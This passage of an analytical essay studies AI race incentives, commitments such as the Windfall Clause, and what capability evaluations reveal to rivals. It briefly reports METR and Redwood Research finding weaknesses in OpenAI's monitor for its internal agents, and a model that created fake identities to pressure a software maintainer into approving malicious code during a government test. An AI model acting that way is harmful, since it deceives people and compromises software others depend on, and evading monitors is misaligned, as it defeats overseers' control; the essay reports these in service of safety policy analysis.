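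In that case, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead will both agree to donate the entire prize if they value a donated prize at least about 60 per cent as much as one they keep. The promise helps them because, when the winner has to give everything away, neither firm gains by sacrificing safety to win, so the prize is much more likely to survive.

Bova and colleagues then let the firms choose a clause after everyone's capabilities have become public. They found that firms are often willing to accept a wider range of clauses than when they choose beforehand, although the insurance argument suggests there would be fewer agreements. When the race is close, the leader knows that it would have to run a serious risk of disaster to stay in front. It also knows how close the race is, so it can pledge just enough to make full safety worthwhile. Firms that sign early have to pledge the entire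 prize to guarantee this. Early agreement does better in the most hostile races, and often when there are many firms.

This is a counterexample to the idea that agreements have to come before the results. It works because the clause improves safety, and that benefit remains once the results are known. But a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win, so it has no use for a clause. If capabilities are spread evenly, as the model assumes, the paper's formulas imply that the leader in the standard case is that far ahead about 56 per cent of the time.

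Bova and colleagues conclude that firms will rarely want to withdraw from an early clause once they know who leads. That seems too optimistic for the strongest version of the clause, in which the two firms pledge the entire prize. If they value a donated prize at 60 per cent of one they keep, the same formulas imply that the leader would prefer no clause in about 72 per cent of races. In most of these, the leader would be completely safe even without the clause, so leaving would deprive the good causes of money without adding to the danger. In the rest, which make up 16 per cent of all races, leaving would bring back some risk of disaster.

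The clause remains a proposal. No leading developer appears to have signed one.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival comes closer to a real commitment. OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

The promise does the opposite of insuring OpenAI, since if OpenAI fell behind, it would have to help the winner without any right to a share of the prize. The promise makes more sense as a way to reduce danger, because a leader with one fewer competitor can spend longer on safety. The charter also says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed.

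The timing is also awkward. OpenAI made the promise before anyone knew who would lead, but it left the hardest questions until a rival was close to success. By then the leader would negotiate the terms knowing how strong its position was, and OpenAI would have to judge whether that particular competitor was careful enough to deserve help.

OpenAI has since put less weight on the idea. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out the beliefs that guide the company's work and doesn't repeat the charter's promise, which Euronews (2026) also reported. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, but he doesn't name a trigger or say who would stop. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not visibly withdrawn the promise.

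### Renting computing power is not insurance

Developers do supply one another with computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which had bought xAI, the developer of the competing Grok models. The deal soon grew, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side able to leave on 90 days' notice. After a further expansion, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) reports from Anthropic's October filing that it may spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Neither side can give notice before early 2027, after which either can leave on 90 days' notice.

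Anthropic and SpaceX both had ordinary commercial reasons for the Colossus 1 rental. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold, but they were growing at a rate of 80 times a year, which left it badly short of computing power, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres and was not using it fully, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026).

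In an insurance contract, who pays depends on who turns out to be lucky. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX doesn't work this way, because Anthropic pays for the chips whether its next model is the best in the world or a disappointment. The deal also provides little protection because SpaceX can end it at short notice once the initial period is over. If a test then showed that Anthropic was pulling ahead, SpaceX could give notice and demand new terms or take back the chips for its own models.

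Musk came closest to setting a safety condition. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as reserving the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". That condition concerns danger rather than which company is ahead. Willison presumes that Musk would decide whether it had been met.

The rental income does give SpaceX some protection if its own models fall behind. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was earning more than half its money by renting computing power to those two developers. Musk warned that this might prove more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. SpaceX has also told the American securities regulator that it could easily replace Anthropic as a customer because computing power is so scarce. The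 protection from renting therefore depends on demand across the industry, and a slump that hurt every developer would hurt the rental business too.

Access to models raises a similar problem, since a supplier can often withdraw it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay about what the United States might offer other countries in return for restraint, lists monitored access to American models among the possible benefits. It distinguishes these benefits from a share of power, such as a say in how the most advanced systems are used. A country asked to give up its own AI programme may insist on power, because it could otherwise end up with nothing if the United States broke its word. A company asked to stop training its own models would have much the same worry about a rival's offer of access.

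Two developers could insure each other with computing power by agreeing, before testing their next models, that whichever first crosses a certain capability threshold will give the other a fifth of its chips for the following two years. No leading developers appear to have announced such an agreement.

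## How do developers behave in race models once they know who is ahead?

Without an agreement, developers still have to decide how fast to go and how careful to be. Each will reject a deal that leaves it worse off than it expects to be acting alone, so anything that changes the race also changes the bargaining. AI developers may react to news about who is ahead in ways that make a disaster more or less likely. For example, a company that learns it is only just ahead may cut its safety work to stay there. In the example of the two neighbours, by contrast, news revealed whose house would burn but did not change the chance of a fire.

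Race models describe what each party does on its own, given what it knows about itself and its rivals. In most of these models, the parties cannot sign agreements.

### A race between skill and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely, and a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster for everyone. Bova and colleagues added the Windfall Clause to a race with the same rules.

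A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its own "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 per cent, but its AI would have only a 90 per cent chance of working. Its overall chance of success would fall slightly below one half, so both teams stay completely safe and there is no risk of disaster.

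If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.8 will probably win even with a safety level of 0.9. A team with a capability of 0.4 can win only if its rival is even weaker, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2. The stronger team always wins, so most of the danger comes from races between two weak teams. The average chance of disaster is one in three.

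If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the laggard 1.25. If both are completely safe, the leader wins by 0.25. The laggard can overtake by cutting its safety level to just under 0.75, and has an incentive to, since it gets nothing from losing. The leader then has to cut its own safety to regain the lead, and the two keep cutting until the laggard's safety level reaches zero. By then the leader's safety level is 0.25, so it wins with a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

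With full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead when the lead is below 1. In a quarter of races the lead is 1 or more, and the leader can be completely safe and still win. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 5 in 12, or about 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following results for this case and others.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
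|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first case, most of the extra danger appears when each team learns its own capability, before anyone publishes results. For a developer that tests its own models, the private result would therefore matter more than the announcement. When enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, as in the fourth case, publishing can help, because the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. With five fierce rivals, the race is already so dangerous that information makes little difference.

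Ignorance is safest in every row, but it requires a team to know nothing about even its own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this came close to describing AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. It is a poor description of a company that trains and tests new models all the time. For such companies, it is more useful to compare private with public knowledge, and the results of that comparison depend heavily on the race model's assumption about luck.

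### When luck decides the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the higher score wins every time, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model, with states in place of teams, but let the weaker performer win sometimes. If a state's score is k and its rival's is r, its chance of winning is

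1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k − r))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and almost always when m is 30.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the race is always at least as safe when no state knows any state's capability as when each state knows only its own. Making every state's capability public can make the race safer or more dangerous than when each state knows only its own. In one case they plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6 and more dangerous above that.

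In race models, learning who is ahead can make states compete more or less, depending on the gap between them. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard can see that cutting safety won't be enough to catch up and the leader has little fear of being overtaken. A weak state that doesn't know the gap may take the risk anyway, hoping that its rival is just as weak. States that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead.

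Luck weakens the second force quickly. If two equally matched states have the same safety level and one lowers its own by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 65 per cent when m is 6, but only to about 52 per cent when m is 1. So small a gain hardly justifies a greater risk of disaster, so close rivals soon become more careful as luck matters more. A state that knows only its own capability has less reason to adjust, because the gap between winner and loser is on average wide enough that a little more luck barely changes its chances.

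Even without luck, publication does little harm in the case Armstrong and colleagues plot. Under their formulas, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if neither state knows its own or the other's capability, and 49.5 per cent if each knows only its own. It is still 49.5 per cent if each also knows the other's, so almost all the added risk comes from states learning their own capability.

Decisiveness can change during a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take and was spending much more on speed than on safety. If AI follows the same course, public news about who is ahead will do more good early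 in the race and more harm near the end.

They also use the Cold War to illustrate both forces. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them. The United States believed it was far behind and built as fast as it could, but by 1961 it had found that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they don't test it. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

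### Leaders that wait and laggards that gamble

Both of these models give each party a single choice. In a longer race, a developer can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and can always see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can deploy the best version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy it without risk.

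A laggard that expects to lose may gamble on a system it barely understands, but only if it hates the idea of losing and the crude system has a reasonable chance of working. Under those conditions, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with less risk. If it minds losing only moderately, or is too weak to have much hope, it holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous when it draws level. News that a capable rival has fallen behind can therefore be as dangerous as news of a tie, so the close rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model are not always the ones to worry about.

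News about how dangerous the technology is affects developers differently from news about who is ahead. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy the best version they have if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard stops deploying. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, at least until the laggard catches up. Finding that the technology is riskier than expected could therefore make the race as a whole safer, while a modest safety improvement could make it more dangerous by encouraging both states to deploy.

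*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state can lose far more in a catastrophe than it could gain by winning. If the states expect a bad enough catastrophe, both pause without a treaty. Otherwise, they tend to race when they are close. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the laggard takes its small chance of overtaking. Fudenberg and Koh also find that self-interested firms can hold back without a contract when the danger is great enough.

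Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier when the states are less sure that either could win. This agrees with the claim that uncertainty helps cooperation, although for a different reason. The states in their model, which share nothing and have no insurance, pause because sprinting is less attractive when it may not lead to a win.

### A warning can also be news about the race

Developers rarely announce their progress for its own sake and are more likely to reveal it by accident, for example through a safety warning. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, outsiders can protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival will suspect that the laboratory has made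 progress and may speed up to catch up.

Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival wants to speed up only if it thinks a laboratory has at least a 50 per cent chance of being advanced. If all these laboratories gave warnings, the rival would react every time. But an advanced laboratory has more to lose from a chase, so if the rival always reacted, most advanced laboratories would keep quiet, and the remaining warnings would come mainly from laboratories that weren't worth chasing. The rival therefore reacts to only some warnings, just often enough that a laboratory giving a warning has a 50 per cent chance of being advanced.

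Paying laboratories to report can increase the number of chases faster than the number of warnings. As long as the rival reacts to only some warnings, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the share that provoke a chase, so the number of chases quadruples. Someone who looked only at the warnings would not notice the problem, because the mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories issuing them stays the same.

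Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too big, evidence of progress would discourage the rival, much as distant laggards give up in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. There is some evidence that companies react to one another's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. However, OpenAI was responding to news of success, so the example does not show that a warning about danger would have the same effect.

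### People playing a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can see who is ahead. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each player chose a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and always paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever had gone further won a prize worth £2, but only the winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

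Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions came true. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but in the main sample of 338 people, both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 per cent of the time. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose it 64 per cent of the time. The researchers also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they would play, but it didn't.

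The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing these results. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an unsafe move. Two versions of their fullest model, one of which adjusts for the player's first move, gave these results:

| Factor | Without first move | With first move |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
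| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect. A coefficient of 0.640 means the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high after the rival made one. Being a step ahead lowered the odds by 21 or 26 per cent, depending on the version.

The evidence about falling behind is weak. The figures for race position apply only when both players had just made safe moves. If a player had just made an unsafe move, being ahead is linked in the same models with more unsafe play rather than less. Position also has a small positive coefficient in simpler models that ignore how it combines with previous moves. These results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe moves put players ahead, so a reckless player will often be in the lead. In a different type of model, planned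 in advance to study appetite for risk, the effects of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and of position (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Even the fullest exploratory model leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo R² of 0.04 on a scale where 0.2 would be excellent.

The tendency to copy a rival's unsafe move is more convincing. If companies behave the same way, an evaluation result that makes one of them speed up could lead the others to speed up too. But the players were individuals competing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a serious AI disaster would hurt everyone. More importantly for the timing of agreements, every player could see the score throughout, so we can't tell whether knowing who was ahead made anyone less careful. That would require a comparison group that couldn't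 see the score.

Language models playing the same game are no more consistent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found that they differed in how they reacted to rivals and to their own place in the race. Models that recalled the rules well did not always keep track of the game.

### Adding an agreement to the race

Developers in the race models have a reason to agree early besides insurance. In Armstrong and colleagues' first case, each team has an expected payoff of 0.5 if neither team ever learns its own or the other's capability. If they know that both capabilities will become public, each team's expected payoff falls to about 0.29, because the race will probably become dangerous. Although neither team is risk-averse, both would gain by promising in advance to stay completely safe and to give each an even chance of the prize.

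None of the race models described so far allows such a promise, but we can work out what would happen if the teams tried to agree after learning who is ahead. A leader with a lead of 0.25 can expect only 0.25 from racing, so it would accept an even chance of winning safely, while a leader with a lead of 0.75 expects 0.75 and would refuse. Leaders would accept an even chance in about 44 per cent of races, which are the closest and most dangerous ones, and the overall chance of disaster would fall from 42 per cent to about 8 per cent.

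Unequal terms could remove the remaining danger. The leader that refused an even chance of winning would accept an 80 per cent chance, and the laggard would prefer the other 20 per cent to nothing. If both teams know the size of the gap, can divide the prize as they like and will keep their word, they can agree in every race where there is any danger to remove. Waiting until they know who is ahead would then change only how they divide the gain, as in the earlier example of a restraint deal.

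An early agreement also needs the last of these. If the teams signed equal terms in advance, the leader would turn out to be ahead by more than 0.5 in about 56 per cent of races, and would then do better by leaving the agreement to race. Before the teams learn who is ahead, both would be completely safe anyway, so the promise matters only once one of them has a reason to break it.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader and a laggard who can still make a deal after the gap between them is known. The laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with nuclear power. The deal can be self-enforcing because the laggard could start racing again if the leader stopped sharing. A leader that paid in cash, by contrast, could stop once it was too far ahead to catch. When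 winning matters a great deal, however, they find that the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

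## What do capability evaluations reveal, and to whom?

In the race models, developers learn only how capable each of them is. Real evaluations can also reveal how dangerous a level of capability is for everyone and whether a party is keeping an agreement. Only information about who is ahead, and by how much, destroys insurance in the way Hirshleifer described. Evidence of danger can make a pause more attractive even to the leader, and a reliable check on compliance makes an agreement easier to trust.

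### Rank, danger and compliance

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show how the models rank and which company has the stronger public model, but very little about whether any of the models is dangerous.

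OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity was information about a danger. Anyone responsible for a well-protected computer system needed to know about it, regardless of which company had built the model.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, produced an example of compliance information when they spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If developers promised each other to monitor their agents, they would need tests like this to find out who was keeping the promise.

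One evaluation often provides all three kinds of information. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Rivals can use that estimate to judge how quickly Anthropic is moving. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which is a warning to everyone that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If developers had agreed to pause once AI doubled the pace of research, the same evidence would help to show whether Anthropic had to pause.

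When a test reveals both who is ahead and how dangerous racing is, its effect depends on how much danger it reveals. In the earlier restraint example, racing carried a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a developer that knew it was ahead wanted a payment of at least 3 to accept equal terms. Suppose the test that identifies the leader also shows that the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The leader now expects 6 from racing instead of 8, so it would accept equal terms for a payment of 1. If the test had revealed only the danger, each developer would expect 3 from racing and would accept a joint pause worth 5.

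### Who learns first?

A developer has some idea of its evaluation results before training starts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) argues that companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 should already be predicting how capable their models will be. They could tell governments or the public whether they expect to approach a threshold. But they may be reluctant to publish their forecasts, because competitors could change their own release plans in response.

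During training, the developer can follow the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word after "I really like". The pretraining loss is the average over all the words. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

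Outside evaluators may learn about a model next. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic reviewed and edited the text. METR believed the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. A rival relying on public scores in late September would have compared Astra with a weaker model than Anthropic's best.

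Some governments run their own tests. Anthropic says that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Governments also depend on what companies choose to tell them. Under the Seoul commitments, developers should give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details they can't safely publish.

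Rivals and the public often have to wait until a model is released to see its evaluation results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes estimates in that series only for models already public, and that each evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. Public rankings therefore leave out the newer, unreleased models that companies are competing with.

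The public version of a result can also be less informative than the private one. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. A rival that saw only the public statement could reasonably have imagined a much lower number.

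### How much shared ignorance is left?

By late 2026, developers know a good deal about where they stand now. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

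It is clearer how fast models' time horizons are growing than how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current rate. Because such an error would affect every company's models, it is harder to tell how close they are to a threshold than which company is ahead.

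OpenAI gave its rivals another clue on 22 November, when it published the pretraining losses of models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, conceded that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures, possibly including limits based on loss, were urgent enough to justify it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by 0.156 a year. The data also include an unreleased model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this model improves further on GPT-6.2 Astra, so rivals could see some of OpenAI's progress before it reached the public rankings.

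Outsiders may have guessed much of this already. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that public information could explain most of the jump, because outsiders knew that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and had then combined two years of research in one model. Loss figures are also a poor guide to how models rank in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Mowshowitz adds that companies use different training data and divide text into different units, so their losses are hard to compare.

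The size of a lead matters a great deal in the race models, but the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can show only that one model is better than another, not how much better. Who leads also depends on the test. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 167 to 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, although Astra was ahead overall. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

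Insurance depends on who will lead when a future threshold arrives. Suppose there are two developers, and each new generation of models has a 20 per cent chance of changing which one leads. Today's leader then has an 80 per cent chance of leading after one generation, 68 per cent after two and 61 per cent after three. The table shows the surplus at these odds, using the neighbours' formula, 50p(1 − p), and the surplus if the chance of a change is only 5 per cent per generation. The largest possible surplus is 12.5.

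| Generations until the threshold | Surplus if the lead changes 20% of the time | Surplus if the lead changes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 5.9 |

If the lead changes often, two developers can know exactly who is ahead today and still insure each other against a threshold three generations away with almost no loss. The narrow gap between OpenAI and Anthropic makes frequent changes plausible. But if AI speeds up research most at the company with the best AI, the leader could pull away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further.

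Present scores may also be a poor guide to which company will first automate AI research, since research takes judgement as well as coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Forecasts can change quickly too. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

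### Why private results tend to come out

A developer usually learns its own results first, so its rivals have to wonder why it is willing to sign a commitment. In the example of the two neighbours, that suspicion left only half the surplus that would have remained if both had heard the news.

The economists Grossman and Milgrom argued in 1981 that people who can prove what they know will usually end up revealing it, a result called unravelling. Suppose developers' test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a higher score earns better terms. If nobody published, rivals would assume that a silent developer had the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would want to publish. Rivals would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, and everyone above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

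The neighbours would do better if A could prove good news. B would then take silence to mean bad news, and they could reach a deal in either case, with a surplus of 8. That is more than the average of 4 when B is suspicious, but 4.5 less than they could have had by signing before A heard anything. Independent verification can therefore remove adverse selection, but it does so by making rank public, which brings back the Hirshleifer effect.

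Something like unravelling may have happened with pretraining loss. After OpenAI published its figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described this as "responding in kind" and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Anthropic may simply have been reciprocating, so this one exchange is weak evidence of unravelling.

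*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons why unravelling can fail. Disclosure may be costly, or others may not know whether a silent party has anything it can prove. For instance, METR's time-horizon page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate, and cites METR's limited capacity. A missing score is therefore little evidence of weakness. In Ding's model of safety warnings, silence can even suggest strength, because an advanced laboratory has more to lose if a warning sets off a chase.

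### Revealing a result only to a partner who won't exploit it

A result may also reveal more than the other side needs to know. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 can accept it or go to war. Because Country 1 doesn't know how strong Country 2's army is, it may offer a strong opponent too little, which would lead to a costly war. Inspectors could measure the army, but they would also discover which of two places is Country 2's weak point, and Country 1 could then make a surprise attack there. A strong Country 2 therefore prefers to keep the inspectors out, even though this leads to war.

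DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party commits itself through a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device before acting. The program reveals its owner's information and carries out the agreed plan only if the other program will do the same. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other party. Country 2 could then admit inspectors once Country 1 had bound itself not to attack. They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in which each party, based on its private information, expects to do at least as well as it could if the others punished it.

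AI developers face a similar weak point, because evidence that a model is capable may also show a rival how to build one. But companies have no devices that could bind them so completely. DiGiovanni and Clifton treat their result as an upper limit on cooperation and say these abilities are beyond current systems.

Conditional disclosure also cannot restore all the lost insurance, because each party already knows its own result when it commits. Suppose neighbour A has privately learned that it has an 80 per cent chance of being lucky. If the worst B can do is refuse a deal, A will still demand at least 81 of the 125 units.

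### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider that both sides trust could do part of the same job by examining the evidence and reporting only the conclusion. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team much the same access to its systems as an employee has. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

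Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

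Redaction can let an evaluation inform the public about danger while revealing less about how a developer ranks against its rivals. METR's earlier study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), publishes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore learned how worried METR was without rivals learning as much about how Anthropic was making progress. However, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

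The same study produced less compliance information than METR had planned. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a check partway through, which covered how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An agreement to devote a fixed share of computing power to safety would depend on that check.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could leave OpenAI knowing a result that its rivals don't, and they would then have to negotiate under suspicion for longer. METR now works with both companies and may learn how they compare before either does, but neither appears to have asked it to help them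 negotiate.

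## What happened to if-then commitments as results came in?

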